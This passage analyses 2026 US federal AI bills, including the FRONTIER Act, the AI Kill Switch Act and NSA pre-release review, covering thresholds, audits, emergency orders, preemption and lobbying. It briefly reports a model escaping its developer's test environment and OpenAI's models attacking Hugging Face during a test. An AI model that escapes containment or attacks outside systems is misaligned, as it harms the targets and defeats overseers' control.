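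### The Great American AI Act and its successor

On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed the order on early access to models, Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would preempt state laws in exchange for federal duties. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

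The draft borrowed much of its frontier chapter from the state laws, including published safety frameworks and incident reports. It added audits every six months by licensed private organisations and assigned CAISI to receive incident reports and order extra audits. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. FPF points out that development and use are hard to separate. A state rule on chatbots could count as regulating either one if a company had to retrain its model to comply.

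House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, but considered the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action.

On July 23 the same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. They dropped the draft's chapters on subjects such as the workforce and education, and rewrote the parts on frontier models. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day.

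| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 training operations | Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that took over $100 million of computing |
| Compulsory outside checks | Audits of large developers every six months | Yearly audits of large developers; continuing assessment of very large ones | None before an incident |
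| Role of the US institute | Receives incident reports and can order audits | None in the sponsors' summary; a new under secretary at Commerce does this work | None |
| Who can stop a model | A court, if an attorney general seeks an injunction | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident |
| What a court can review | The request for an injunction | Final orders, and constitutional claims at any time | Any shutdown order |
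| State AI laws | Laws on model development displaced for three years | Laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports displaced with no end date | Left in place |

### Who would be covered, and by what standard

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new release and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit.

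Because each tier requires both conditions, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on training but earned only $40 million, perhaps because it kept its best models for internal research, would escape the framework and the audit. The under secretary could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them. Nor could the under secretary lower the computing threshold, even though more efficient training methods make it possible to build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations.

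Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the under secretary. The assessor would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The definition turns a safety question into a cost-benefit test. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

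expected damage = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

If the model's benefits came to $20 billion, the bill, read literally, would allow its release. An assessor could give extra weight to catastrophes, but the bill sets no upper limit on risk. The people who bear the risk may also not be those who receive the benefits.

The rules for assessors are stricter. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. The company would have to publish a redacted version of each assessment within 30 days. The White House accord requires neither a licensed auditor nor publication. But licensed assessors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be their main incentive to be careful.

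Unlike California's law, the bill would also count loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if it hurt no one. The bill would very probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Republican Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited a model's escape that week from its developer's test environment as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

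### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most direct response to the export controls on Anthropic is section 8. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill measures that risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The procedure would work as follows:

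1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent for that. The order must describe the danger and set out the conditions for lifting it.
2. Congress receives a copy within three days.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, show the company the information behind the order and bear the burden of justifying it.
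4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To go on, the Secretary needs a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.

Under the bill, a company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could strike it down as arbitrary. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic could not challenge the export controls on its models as arbitrary in June, because export controls are exempt from that kind of review. Those controls lasted 18 days. A provisional order that short would end before any court could consider whether the evidence supported it, and no court could consider that later unless a final order followed.

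The bill's definition of the risk might not have helped Anthropic much either. Anthropic's best argument was that weaker models could reproduce the result that had alarmed officials, but the bill excludes information only if it is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. Under the bill, Anthropic would have had a better argument that no attack causing a billion dollars in damage was imminent.

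Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. This would prevent a repeat of what happened in June if officials gave the same reason. Officials could avoid the clause by citing a different reason, such as foreign spies' access to a model, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real one. The Center for American Progress had asked for broader safeguards, with disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override for any restriction on a model, whatever law officials used. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress notice of each order but no override.

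### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the draft's, but it has no expiry date. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. Because California's law is already in force, the state could argue that its obligations are not "new" and so are not preempted.

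General laws would survive, so California could continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI. State rules on child safety and on how people use AI would also survive. The clause may even spare the strictest kind of frontier law, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, because such a ban does not require disclosure, audits or reporting. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 contained a ban of this kind. As worded, the clause could displace California's moderate statute and leave the state free to pass a harsher one, though developers would surely contest that reading.

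Safety groups wanted Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gave the FRONTIER Act a mixed welcome in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). On September 16, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders that the government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to add their own rules.

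### Shutdown orders and NSA review

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

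The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. That would give it faster access to a judge than the FRONTIER Act would, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered, and the bill sets no deadline for the court.

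This bill cannot prevent the release of a dangerous model, because its emergency power begins only after an incident. Incidents include loss of control and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, but there is an awkward exemption for anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that the exemption covers such an attack. The government could reply that a model loose on the internet has left the test. The bill's text is dated July 13, and it was introduced on July 23. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed the attack only days before the introduction, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

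The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on September 18, would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The agency would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would turn the invitation in Trump's June order into a requirement and extend it beyond hacking.

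The choice of agency affects how much the public would learn. Trahan defended her bill by saying it kept AI safety in the open at the Commerce Department, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than Commerce does, but it works mostly in secret. A law could assign the testing to the NSA and still require another body to publish the rules and the outcome of each review.

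### Why no bill reached a vote

The summer's hacking incidents and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon prompted senators to negotiate a bill. Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Majority Leader John Thune and Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were working on it, and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected it as early as mid-September. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes Coxon's resignation as a large part of the senators' motive.

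According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators discussed a duty of care under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws. A duty of care adapts to new dangers better than a fixed list of tests, but a company cannot be sure what counts as reasonable until an official or a court decides.

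Several obstacles to legislation then emerged at once. Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Thune doubted that his own bill would gain traction, and his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal close to a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks and opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. Republicans would need Democratic support because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans hold fewer.

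*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15 that Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed the leaders of Congress for a vote on their testing bill. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House accord, signed on September 29, then gave Republicans who preferred self-regulation something to cite in support of their position.

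Democrats continued to make proposals in October. Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on July 23. All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

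Executive action may have weakened the pressure for a statute. In his remark about existing powers, Trump treated the tools used against Anthropic as a reason not to legislate. Hawley drew the opposite conclusion from the same informal reviews. In both cases, members of Congress were reacting to a scheme that the executive had already built and whose terms they could not see.

### What companies and their campaign groups want

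OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all asked for a national standard, but OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how strict it should be. Anthropic wants officials to have the power to block unsafe releases, while OpenAI has asked for a quick and predictable review.

Companies are split more sharply in their campaign spending. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, got its largest backing from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. It supports candidates who favour a light national framework, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Brockman as a donor and OpenAI as a company have therefore supported different policies, or at least different degrees of regulation, at the same time. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20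 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

### Whether federal testing would burden smaller rivals

David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The charge reflects an old suspicion in economics that a big company may welcome a rule with a fixed cost, because the cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

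The FRONTIER Act would do little of this. Its Republican sponsor, Scott Franklin, said it covered only a handful of companies, and the bill's thresholds are consistent with that. A developer at the bottom of the large tier spends at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. If audits and paperwork cost it $3 million a year, that would be 0.9% of its AI spending. A developer at the bottom of the very large tier spends ten times as much, so if its heavier duties cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.3%. The smaller company would pay a larger share, but neither share is large enough to determine who can compete, and a start-up without a frontier model would pay nothing.

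The companies' behaviour also fits the theory badly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, whose audit requirement would have exempted smaller developers. If they had seen audits mainly as a barrier to rivals, they should have supported it. A desire for preemption and predictability explains their positions better. One federal law would replace several state ones, and after June 2026 it would also give developers written limits on a power that officials were already using.

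Delay is a more serious problem for smaller rivals than the cost of an audit. OpenAI kept experts in Washington to answer testers' questions about GPT-5.6. A new developer with one strong model and few staff could not easily do the same, and it could lose most of its lead during a month's wait. Mandatory NSA review would therefore be more likely to cause harmful delays than the FRONTIER Act's audits, unless Congress set a deadline for the agency and published the criteria.
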